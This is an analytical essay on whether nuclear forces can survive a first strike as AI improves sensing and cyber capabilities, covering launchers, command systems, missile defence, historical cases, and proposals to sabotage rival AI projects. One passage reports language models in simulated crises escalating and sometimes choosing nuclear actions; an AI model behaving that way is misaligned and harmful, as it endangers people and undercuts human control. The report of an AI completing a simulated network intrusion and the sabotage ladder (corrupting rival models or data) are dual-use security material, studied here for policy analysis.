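When the American-led coalition searched for Iraq's mobile launchers in 1991, it controlled the air and could fly over the launch areas for weeks, conditions no attacker could expect over Russia or China. Even so, the *Gulf War Air Power Survey*, the official American study of the air campaign, found no indisputable proof that coalition aircraft had destroyed a single mobile launcher. Some targets crews reported hitting may have been decoys or ordinary trucks.

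Sensors have improved greatly since the 1991 Gulf War. Radar satellites can image the ground through cloud and at night, drones can stay over an area for many hours, and images reach analysts almost at once. But an attacker attempting a disarming strike would not get a second chance to find a launcher it had missed, whereas the coalition in 1991 could try again the next night.

In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), Wu Riqiang, a Chinese nuclear-policy scholar, examined whether China could count on retaliating at all after a nuclear first strike. He modelled a Soviet strike in 1984 and American strikes in 2000 and 2010, and found that China's ability to retaliate was far from assured in all three cases. He concluded that China had a low standard for effective deterrence and relied on its opponents' uncertainty about whether a first strike would succeed.

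Wu's result supports both sides of the argument. China's forces were vulnerable for decades, and nobody attacked them. But deterrence that depends on an attacker's uncertainty weakens if the attacker can reduce that uncertainty, and better image analysis might make this possible. China's forces have also grown a great deal since 2010, so Wu's model is a poor guide to how many weapons would survive now.

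### What AI image analysis changes

Image-recognition software mainly reduces the second part of the delay, the time it takes to find the launcher in the image. In June 2025 the director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, said the agency had begun circulating some intelligence reports that AI had produced without human involvement. Suppose people take an hour to search a set of images and software takes one minute. With a ten-minute flight and an immediate decision to fire, the delay falls from 70 minutes to 11, and the area that might contain the launcher shrinks by a factor of about 40.

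That is a large gain, but software can't find a launcher that left its garage after the satellite passed. Only more satellites or drones can shorten the time between passes, and the American constellation of several hundred spy satellites may be doing so. Frequent images and fast analysis together endanger mobile launchers more than either does alone.

An attacker could also time a strike on land-based launchers more easily than one on submarines. An underwater drone can't easily report that it is following a submarine, but a satellite can send down an image almost at once, so the attacker would have a good idea of when it could see every launcher and could wait for such a moment. If it could see each of ten launchers 95% of the time, independently, it would see all ten at once about 60% of the time. With 100 launchers, this falls to about 0.6%. A state with few launchers might therefore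 be exposed for much of every day.

The defender might also fool the software, either by tampering with the examples it learns from or by altering what it sees. In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues knew of no complete remedy for the second method. Press thinks this protection will fade, because machine learning is good at finding faint patterns and will have more and more data to learn from. He may be right about launchers that drive around in peacetime, but he is less convincing about wartime, when the defender can use vehicles, covers and routes that it has never let anyone photograph.

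### Decoys, tunnels and jamming

A decoy that works against a camera may not work against a radar or a heat sensor. As attackers combine more kinds of sensor, a convincing decoy has to resemble a launcher in more ways, so it costs more. The defender can also make real launchers look like ordinary lorries. An attacker that wanted to be sure of finding them would then have to track much of the country's traffic.

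Tunnels are a simpler way to hide launchers, because satellites can't see into them and a launcher needs to come out only to fire. An attacker that knows where the entrances are can try to collapse them and trap the launcher inside without finding it. The defender can dig more exits, including some it doesn't use before a war. Press describes ground sensors that use vibration, sound or radiation to identify vehicles near important sites, but the attacker would have to plant them deep inside the defender's territory and keep them working.

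The defender can also jam a radar satellite by sending out enough radio noise to hide a launcher's echoes. Jamming shows the attacker that the area may contain something worth hiding, so the defender would have to jam empty areas as well. It is easier to move launchers between satellite passes, because the orbits are predictable and a crew that knows it has a 90-minute gap can drive up to 60 km. With hundreds of satellites overhead there may be no gaps, and crews would have to rely more on tunnels and jamming.

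Moving launchers would be much easier to hit with a weapon that could change course towards them. Press explains that American nuclear weapons generally don't accept such corrections from outside because the signals might fail in a nuclear war, an enemy might fake them, and the receiver would give the enemy a way into the weapon. One expert told him that if America's enemies let their own weapons receive updates, "we'd be in there in a minute". An attacker chasing launchers with nuclear missiles would have to accept that risk, or use conventional weapons from close by.

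### What an attack on the command system would have to achieve

A state may have hundreds of missiles but only a few places from which its leaders can order their use. Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* argues that better accuracy and sensing have made nuclear command systems in particular less likely to survive an attack. Concrete protects bunkers less than it once did, though Winter-Levy points out that the deepest ones are an exception. An attacker can also search for mobile command posts, including airborne ones, with many of the sensors it uses to search for launchers.

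A cyber operation might replace some of these attacks or make them easier. To prevent retaliation, it would have to reach the necessary systems, stay hidden until the attack and then work at the right minute. It would also have to affect every channel that could carry a launch order. The attacker could not test it on the real system without risking discovery. If the network went silent, that might mean the operation had succeeded or that the defender had noticed the intrusion and switched to another channel.

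The operation would also have to last long enough, and how long depends on the force. Delaying an order by half an hour could be enough against silos, because by then the attacker's warheads would have destroyed them. Mobile launchers that survive the first attack could fire hours later, and submarines can wait for weeks. A brief failure of the command system is therefore most dangerous for a state that relies on silos or on launchers in garrison.

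Isolation means keeping a system off outside networks. It protects against a remote intruder, but less well against a disloyal employee or equipment tampered with before delivery. Redundancy means having several ways to send the same order. If a state has four independent channels and an attacker has a 90% chance of disabling each, the chance of disabling all four is about 66%. If all four depend on the same flawed software, that chance may be as high as 90%.

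AI has become much better at breaking into ordinary networks. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The test is good evidence that AI can carry out intrusions that used to take skilled people many hours, without a person guiding each step.

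This test is much weaker evidence about nuclear command. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. An attacker that set off an alarm on a launch network might lose everything and start the war it hoped to win. The model also started with access to the network, but gaining access is likely to be the hardest part of attacking an isolated system. The test also did not require the attack to take effect at a chosen minute across several unrelated networks. AI models have improved since April, but better scores on similar tests would leave the same doubts.

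A defender that searches its own software with the same models has the advantage of seeing the source code. It may still be slow to fix the flaws it finds, because a government has to test every change to a launch system carefully. A sudden jump in a rival's cyber capability would be most dangerous in the months before those fixes were finished.

### Golden Dome and the warheads that get through

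In January 2025 President Trump ordered a national missile defence against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles from any adversary, including Russia and China. Earlier American defences against long-range missiles were meant mainly to stop a small attack from a country such as North Korea. The programme, now called Golden Dome, is supposed to include interceptors in orbit that hit missiles soon after launch. When Trump presented the plan in May 2025, he put the cost at $175 billion, said it would be working in about three years and promised a success rate close to 100%.

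That month, the Congressional Budget Office gave a much higher estimate of between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years for the orbiting interceptors alone. That would pay for a constellation able to stop one or two missiles from a country such as North Korea. A defence against Russia or China would need far more interceptors, and adding missiles would then cost less than adding the interceptors to stop them, unless interceptors became much cheaper.

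Even a very good defence can let warheads through. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight* (2016) considers five incoming missiles, each met by one interceptor with a 95% chance of success. The chance that at least one missile gets through is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The group adds that 95% would be very hard to achieve with a single interceptor.

Suppose that a defence stops 90% of warheads. If China launched 600, about 60 would arrive. If an American first strike had left only 20, about two would arrive, and the chance that none did would be 12%. If it had left five, the chance that none arrived would be 59%. A desperate leader might therefore be tempted to strike first and rely on the defence to stop the surviving warheads, even though it would be almost useless against the full force.

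This example understates the difference because it assumes the defence is equally effective against five warheads and 600. A defence has a limited number of interceptors, so it can fire more at each warhead when there are fewer warheads. The next table uses the present American force of 44 long-range interceptors and the 55% chance of success that Pimpale gives for each. It assumes the shots are independent and the defence divides them evenly among the warheads.

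| Warheads launched | Interceptors fired at each | Warheads that arrive, on average | Chance that none arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8, with 4 left over | Less than 0.01 | 99% |
| 11 | 4 | 0.5 | 63% |
| 22 | 2 | 4.5 | Less than 1% |
| 100 | 1 for 44 of them, none for the rest | 76 | Practically zero |

Doubling the number of warheads from 11 to 22 raises the number that arrive tenfold. This helps to explain why Russia and China object to defences that look too small to threaten them. They are thinking about the forces they would have left after an American first strike, and they can't know how many interceptors the United States will have in ten years.

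The figures for small attacks are probably too favourable to the defence, because the shots aren't independent. The Union of Concerned Scientists warns of errors that affect all the interceptors. If there is a 20% chance that the system can't tell warheads from decoys and so misses everything, the chance of stopping all five warheads falls from 99% to 79%. Firing more interceptors wouldn't help. A state with five surviving missiles might therefore gain more from good decoys than from a sixth missile.

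Better radar could help the defence by giving it time to fire, check the result and fire again only if it missed. With up to four shots at each warhead, 44 interceptors could then deal with about 25 warheads on average, instead of 11 if all four shots were fired at once. Press writes that a new semiconductor has made American naval radars 35 times as sensitive, and that a few ships could now protect an area the size of a continent. But a radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so 35 times the sensitivity gives only about 2.4 times the range and six times the area. The interceptors would also have to reach that far to protect the larger area.

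A first strike might also help interceptors in orbit. Only interceptors passing near a launch site can reach a missile while its engines are burning, so a state could overwhelm them by launching many missiles at once from the same area. Crews with damaged communications would find it hard to launch together just after a nuclear attack. If they fired one missile at a time, a new group of interceptors would be in range for each launch.

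### The most exposed arsenals

North Korea's arsenal is the most exposed. It has no ballistic-missile submarine in service, its launchers have little land to hide in, and its main opponent, the United States, has the world's best sensors and a missile defence designed with North Korea in mind. If only a few North Korean missiles survived an attack, the United States would have enough interceptors to fire several at each. North Korea's best protection is its deep tunnels and uncertainty about how many launchers it has.

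Pakistan, which also lacks such submarines, is the next most exposed. It keeps all its warheads in storage, so a surprise attack could destroy many of them before crews had loaded them. To track all 126 of Pakistan's launchers, however, India would need much better satellite coverage than it is known to have. If India bought or built that coverage, Pakistan could become much more vulnerable. India is similarly exposed to China because it deploys only about 12 of its 190 warheads, but its three submarines make a completely successful attack less likely.

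China is safer than it was in the years Wu modelled, because it has more silos and mobile launchers, and a great deal of land. Its weak points are the warheads it keeps in storage and its dependence on early warning to save the missiles in its silos. Russia has more deployed warheads and more experience of dispersing its launchers, so an attacker would have to defeat a larger and more varied force. American silos are as easy to locate as anyone's, but the United States also has many warheads at sea. Britain and France have no land-based missiles. Britain has so few warheads at sea that a strong defence around Russian cities would worry the British government long before it worried the American one.

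## How states act when they doubt their forces

Several governments have doubted their second-strike forces since the 1960s, and their responses are the best available test of the claim that doubt is dangerous. The best-known cases involve the Soviet submarines that the US Navy followed, the Soviet launch system Perimeter, Russia's weapons for getting past missile defences, and China's growing arsenal. These cases probably exaggerate the effect of doubt, because a government that worries but does nothing leaves little evidence for historians.

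### How the Soviet Union protected its submarines

The early Soviet ballistic-missile submarines carried short-range missiles, so they had to cross much of the Atlantic to threaten the United States. On the way they passed between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the US Navy was listening. Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, explain how the tracking worked. Changes in temperature and pressure bend sound back towards one layer of deep water, where it can travel very far with little loss. Microphones on the seabed picked up submarines hundreds of miles away. They couldn't give an exact position, but they narrowed the search enough for an American attack submarine to find the Soviet one and follow it, sometimes for a whole patrol. At least three times in 1970, an American submarine collided with the one it was following.

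The Soviet Union then introduced the Delta class, which entered service in 1972. Its missile had a range of more than 7,800 km (Goswami 2023), enough to hit the United States from Soviet coastal waters. Soviet ships and aircraft could guard the submarines there, and the submarines no longer had to pass the American microphones. An article from the Naval Submarine League, an American association, notes that the American, British and French navies kept shorter-range missiles and relied on stealth. It infers from the Soviet guard forces that Moscow expected an attack on its missile submarines in any war.

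This was mostly a safe response, because a submarine in protected waters has no need to fire early. But in the 1980s the US Navy adapted by planning to hunt the submarines in their home waters and developing listening devices that it could lay there at short notice. A conventional war might then have destroyed some Soviet second-strike forces before anyone used a nuclear weapon.

Historians are less sure why the Soviet Union made the change. Western analysts largely inferred the motive from where the submarines went. A U.S. Naval Institute article (1985) attributes the change to the success of Western submarine hunting and the growing threat from American missiles. But a submarine that entered service in 1972 must have been designed in the 1960s, when American trailing was only becoming routine, so the designers may have wanted the longer range anyway. The evidence for the 1980s is better.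 A spy ring inside the US Navy was supplying Moscow with secrets, and Long and Green report that Soviet behaviour suggests Moscow took the threat to its home waters seriously.

The Soviet Union had been holding its submarines back as a protected reserve for about eight years before American intelligence recognised it, according to CIMSEC's *Brad Dismukes on the Soviet Navy and Attacking Ballistic Missile Nuclear Submarines*. A state can therefore make its forces safer without its rival noticing. That helps if the rival attacks, but it does not persuade the rival that an attack would fail.

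Mobile missiles led to a similar contest on land. According to the Naval Institute article, the Soviet Union had about 75% of its strategic nuclear force on land-based missiles, and the growing accuracy of American weapons pushed it towards mobile ones. The road-mobile SS-25 entered service in 1985. That July, President Reagan issued a directive calling for an urgent programme to attack mobile targets. An official history that Long and Green cite says the aim was to be able to destroy at least 50–75% of the force. The United States also began work on a stealthy drone to watch the launchers from inside Soviet airspace, but cancelled it when the Cold War ended.

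It is hard to tell how well any of this worked, because much of the record is still secret. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praises Long and Green's research but expects critics to object to how often they write "likely", "suggestive" or "could have". Ross also thinks that American success at finding hidden weapons would increase the temptation to strike first in a crisis and lead other major powers to build more weapons. The Soviet case supports the prediction of an arms buildup more clearly than the prediction of a greater temptation to strike first.

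### The Perimeter system

Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, was a Soviet system for ordering retaliation if an attack killed the leadership or cut it off. The Soviet Union first tested it in 1984. The National Interest's *Dead Hand* says that Soviet leaders feared an American first strike backed by defences that could shoot down the surviving Soviet missiles. According to IDA, an American defence research institute, the KGB also ran Operation RYaN from 1981, a major effort to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack.

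Soviet fears had some basis. Long and Green cite an account in which American eavesdroppers found a weakness that would have let the United States stop launch orders from reaching Soviet missiles, submarines and aircraft. The Soviets apparently fixed the weakness, but it isn't clear when, or whether they knew the Americans had found it.

In a crisis, a senior official would have switched on the Soviet system Perimeter, which would then have monitored for signs of a nuclear attack. In the usual account, an officer in a deep bunker had to approve any launch. *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes declassified interviews in which former Soviet officials cast doubt on this account. Some questioned whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed the system, and the interviews raise the possibility that it could launch without human approval. Based on the little that is public, TWZ's *No, The United States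 Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* finds Perimeter very similar to an American system of rockets that would have broadcast launch orders, but only after someone decided to use them.

Fear of Reagan's missile-defence plan can't fully explain why the Soviet Union built Perimeter. Reagan announced the plan in 1983, but Nikita Khrushchev had spoken as early as 1959 of rockets that would fire automatically, and TWZ reports that Soviet work on such systems began in the 1960s. The plan may still have given Soviet leaders a reason to finish Perimeter.

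Perimeter may also have been less dangerous than launch on warning. Leaders who received an uncertain report of an attack could have switched the system on and waited, knowing that retaliation would follow even if they died. That advantage depended on the system never mistaking something else for an attack. Because the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, the system could reassure Soviet leaders but could not deter American ones. Bruce Blair, an expert on Russian weapons, gave the first public details in 1993.

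### Russian weapons meant to get past missile defences

On 1 March 2018 President Putin revealed several unusual nuclear weapons, including the Poseidon torpedo and a cruise missile with a nuclear engine. *Red Glare* (Long, 2018) records that some people called them "crazy". Putin presented them as an answer to American missile defences, which the United States had been free to expand since it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

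The existing defences hardly justify that fear. If an American first strike destroyed 98% of Russia's 1,796 deployed warheads, about 36 would be left. If each of the 44 American interceptors had a 55% chance of success, about 14 warheads would still get through. Russia's worry makes more sense if it is about future defences, since a new weapon takes many years to develop.

Most of these weapons strengthen Russia's ability to retaliate without giving it a reason to fire early. Poseidon would probably take days to cross an ocean, so it would be nearly useless in a surprise attack. It harms stability mainly in peacetime, by giving the United States a reason to build new weapons.

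Doubt about retaliation is only one possible motive. Horowitz points to Russia's conventional weakness, and a government may also want such weapons for prestige or to trade in negotiations. Putin's explanation is weak evidence, because he had reason to blame the United States whatever the real motive was.

### China's larger arsenal

In 2015 Long and Green warned that China would not accept a decisive nuclear disadvantage indefinitely and that an expensive arms race could follow. SIPRI estimated China's stockpile at about 260 warheads that year and 620 in January 2026. The prediction has held up well so far, but the growth doesn't prove that China expanded its arsenal out of fear of American counterforce weapons.

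Chinese specialists have assessed that threat differently. Li Bin concluded that American attempts to follow China's mobile launchers with radar satellites were uncertain at best. Long and Green reply that he considered only satellites, not eavesdropping, stealthy drones or ground sensors. Wu Riqiang, who modelled China's whole nuclear force, was more pessimistic about its ability to retaliate. Li and Wu studied sensors and forces that predate today's AI, so their work is little help in judging how Beijing sees automated research.

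If China's forces had been vulnerable for decades, as Wu's result suggests, doubt alone doesn't explain why China began to expand them so quickly when it did. China may have become less willing to rely on an opponent's uncertainty. It had also grown much richer, and its leaders may have wanted a larger arsenal for political reasons or in case of a war over Taiwan.

States with secure forces have also kept building weapons. In a book discussed in H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-11*, Brendan Green asks why the superpowers continued to compete between 1969 and 1979 although both already had large nuclear forces. He disputes the theory that such forces make further competition pointless. Perkovich (2021), in *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack*, objects that Green attacks a straw-man version of the theory. Whoever is right, the arms race of the 1970s happened, so a growing arsenal alone does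 not show that a government doubts its ability to retaliate.

### Safer and riskier responses

These responses are best compared by whether they force leaders to decide sooner and whether a single error could start a war.

| Response | Example | Pressure to decide quickly | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better hiding | Soviet submarines in home waters, mobile missiles | Falls | The rival builds better sensors |
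| More weapons, or more kinds | China's silos, Russia's Poseidon | Falls | The rival builds more weapons too |
| Launch on warning | Made possible by China's early-warning system | Rises | Leaders believe a false alarm |
| Delegated launch | Perimeter, if an officer had to approve | Falls for leaders | An officer launches by mistake |
| Automatic launch | Perimeter, if nobody had to approve | Falls for leaders | A faulty sensor or program starts a war |

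Hiding mobile launchers is safest when it is routine. If a state sends its launchers into the countryside only during a crisis, its rival may think it is preparing to attack. Long and Green expect a state that fears American counterforce weapons to disperse its forces, delegate launch authority or raise its readiness in a crisis. American sensors would probably detect this, and some officials might then argue for striking before the weapons were out of reach. A state that always keeps some launchers on the move avoids sending that signal.

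Delegation becomes more dangerous as more people have the authority to launch. If each of k officers has an independent yearly chance u of launching wrongly, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − u)ᵏ

If u is 0.01%, one officer is as dangerous as the launch-on-warning policy in the earlier example, and a hundred officers bring the yearly chance to about 1%. Governments seem to understand this risk. Long and Green knew of no evidence that even Pakistan had delegated the use of its shorter-range weapons, though it has strong reasons to do so. They also point out that launcher crews who avoid radio contact would be slow to learn that a war had begun, giving an attacker more time to find them.

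A modern automatic system might use AI to judge whether an attack was under way. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes experiments in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. A later study of 12 newer models had similar results. A model inventing its moves in a game is very different from a program that monitors a few sensors, so the experiments are weak evidence about Perimeter. They are a better argument against letting a general-purpose AI system choose the response.

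### Sabotaging a rival's AI project

A state that fears a rival's research can also attack the research, as the MAIM regime envisages. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

1. **Espionage.** The threatened state finds out what the project is and how far it has got.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Insiders or hackers corrupt the data or the model, ideally so that the damage looks like an ordinary failure.
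3. **Open cyberattacks.** Hackers disable data centres or the power stations that supply them.
4. **Physical strikes.** Missiles or other weapons destroy the data centres.

A state has to spot a rival's project in time and tell a bid for dominance from ordinary commercial AI. Both sides also need to understand the escalation ladder in advance, or one of them may mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. They don't think moving data centres underground would remove the threat, because construction would be slow, hugely expensive and visible, and rivals could act before it was finished.

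A government that trusts its nuclear forces to survive a first strike has less to fear from a rival's AI, and so less reason to risk attacking the rival's AI projects. If it has already lost that trust, it has a strong reason to attack but cannot count on its own weapons to deter retaliation. Threatening such an attack, as in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), therefore makes most sense for a government that trusts its forces today but expects them to become vulnerable later.

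### Three claims behind the threat

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and estimates how likely each is if the earlier ones hold. He uses China as the threatened state and the United States as the leader, but says the roles could be reversed. He adds that Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because it can't compete in AI.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
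|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | About 70% |
| China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% |

Multiplying these gives about 25%, which Delaney treats as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by six months or more. By his definition, however, the delay has already happened if the second claim is true, so the chance of a delay should be 70% of 60%, or 42%. The 25% is the chance that the United States also backs down. That leaves a 17% chance that China seriously damages American AI and the United States refuses to stop, which is probably the most dangerous outcome. These figures all rest on one person's judgement. Lowering or raising every estimate by ten percentage points would change the 25% to 15% or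 39%, respectively.

One objection is that China might not see the danger coming. Delaney replies that China is good at espionage and that American companies probably can't keep it out. But he accepts that predicting what an unprecedented technology will do is much harder than stealing information about it. He also thinks influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that language models will lead to superintelligence. If those people are wrong, China could have excellent intelligence about American laboratories and still fail to act on it.

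Another objection concerns timing. If AI improved over months or a few years, China would probably have time to notice and respond. Much faster progress could take it by surprise, while much slower progress might never give the United States a decisive lead. China would also have no clear moment to act, since the United States could add computing power gradually without crossing an obvious line. Delaney answers that vague lines can still deter. Nobody knows exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down a Russian aircraft, but the possibility still restrains Russia. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because both sides can see an aircraft but may not be sure what is happening inside each other's laboratories.

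The most serious objection is that sabotage could lead to war. American data centres also serve the economy and the armed forces, so Washington might see an attack on them as the start of a larger one. Delaney expects China to begin with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, leaving time to negotiate. He lists possible later steps, including assassinating researchers, launching conventional missiles and exploding nuclear weapons high above the United States to wreck its electronics. The milder steps are far more likely, but each one that fails gives China a reason to try the next.

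Delaney also lists nuclear deterrence among his reasons for doubting the first claim. An early superintelligence might leave dozens of Chinese warheads able to retaliate. If China's leaders were confident of that, they would have much less reason for sabotage.

### Nuclear programmes that rivals left alone

Hendrycks and colleagues mention two earlier proposals for preventive attack. While only the United States had the bomb, the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed attacking the Soviet Union to stop its rise. In the 1960s the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. It sounded out Moscow about joint action in 1963 and found no interest. In September 1964, a month before China tested a bomb, President Johnson's advisers decided they would rather let the test happen than attack China unprovoked.

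Long and Green describe another opportunity that the United States didn't take. In 1960 Andrew Marshall of RAND noted that Soviet bombers needed six to eight hours just to load their weapons. Satellite photographs later convinced President Kennedy that the Soviet Union had no operational missile force, and he ordered a plan for a first strike but never used it.

States have attacked weaker opponents. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. None of the three countries attacked had nuclear weapons. The United States held back against large countries that could have fought back hard, including China before it had the bomb. An attack on American or Chinese data centres would be riskier than any of these, because both countries can retaliate with nuclear weapons.

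A rough condition helps to show what might overcome that caution. A preventive attack is worth the risk, from the threatened state's point of view, if

a · m · L > w · W

where:

- m is the chance that the rival's project would otherwise leave the state at its mercy;
- L is the loss if that happens;
- a is the chance that the attack prevents it;
- w is the chance that the attack leads to a major war;
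- W is the cost of that war.

Suppose a is 50% and the war would be as bad as defeat, so W equals L. If the government puts m at 2%, it should attack only if the chance of war is below 1%. If it puts m at 20%, the limit rises to 10%. A cyberattack might keep the chance of war below 10%, but a missile strike on a nuclear power probably wouldn't.

AI differs from early nuclear programmes in two ways that make the comparison less reassuring. First, sabotage by computer costs less than a bombing raid, and the victim may not be sure who did it. Second, a rival that obtained the bomb could use it to deter an attack, but would still have to fear retaliation if it attacked first. A government that expected AI to free its rival from that fear might put both m and L higher than Johnson's advisers did for China's bomb.

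### Riding out a rival's lead

In nuclear strategy, to ride out an attack means to absorb it and retaliate afterwards. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper by Frelinger and Mueller (2026), applies the idea to AI. It proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's rapidly changing AI-enabled weapons. The aim is to avoid disaster during the race to artificial general intelligence, whoever is ahead, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

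Mueller had already examined MAIM in a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). Another critique, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, rejects the threat of preventive war and proposes that great powers rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

MAIM conflicts with the rideout strategy. MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage, which deters only if data centres are easy to damage, while Frelinger and Mueller want the AI industry to survive damage. Delaney notes that someone who favours MAIM should even avoid the strictest cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what is happening and rely on cyberattacks. Weaker security would also make models easier to steal.

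The great advantage of making second-strike forces more resilient is that a worried state can do it without knowing how far a rival's research has got. It can keep more submarines at sea, repair its command software and move its launchers regularly. Countries such as Pakistan, which could do little lasting damage to a large AI industry, can also take these steps. But new hardware may arrive too late if the rival's research moves fast.

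If a leading state began to protect its data centres against every kind of sabotage, a rival might conclude that it would soon have no way to stop that state's AI project, and attack before the protections were complete. Protecting the nuclear forces first would carry less of this risk, because a submarine that is harder to find doesn't help its owner build superintelligence.

### What governments have agreed

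In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call China's public commitment a valuable first step but say much work remains. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) calls the principle necessary but insufficient, because the nuclear states have no agreed definitions and no way to hold one another to account.

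Read strictly, the statement would rule out a fully automatic version of Perimeter. It would still allow launch on warning, even if the person giving the order had only a few minutes and relied entirely on an AI system's report. It places no limit on sensors, interceptors or cyber weapons, so it does very little to make either government more confident in its second-strike forces.

Axios reported in September 2026 that the two governments had also agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and set up a channel for AI incidents. The channel might help if an AI system caused an accident that looked like an attack. But neither side would learn from talking about an incident whether its submarines were safe, and the agreement does not limit counterforce weapons.

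The Strategic Arms Reduction Talks of the 1980s and early 1990s dealt directly with Soviet and American nuclear weapons, and both governments said they were seeking strategic stability. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that the United States used that idea to tip the nuclear balance in its favour, and that the 1991 treaty reflected the American definition of stability rather than a compromise. A treaty can therefore directly affect confidence in second-strike forces, but it may leave one side less secure than the other.

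Inspectors could also check compliance with those treaties by measuring physical objects. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors used neutron detectors to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No similar measurement can show what an AI system can do or what a military might use it for. Fujimoto and Benz therefore think it may be too early for AI arms control, and suggest starting with measures that make military AI research more transparent.

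The Arms Control Association proposes technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic barriers in command systems that would block AI actions leading towards nuclear escalation. It also wants states to move away from plans for prompt nuclear retaliation. Doing so would reduce the danger of a mistaken launch more than a promise of human control would, because leaders would have time to check whether a warning was real. But the governments most worried about their forces would have the most reason to keep those plans.
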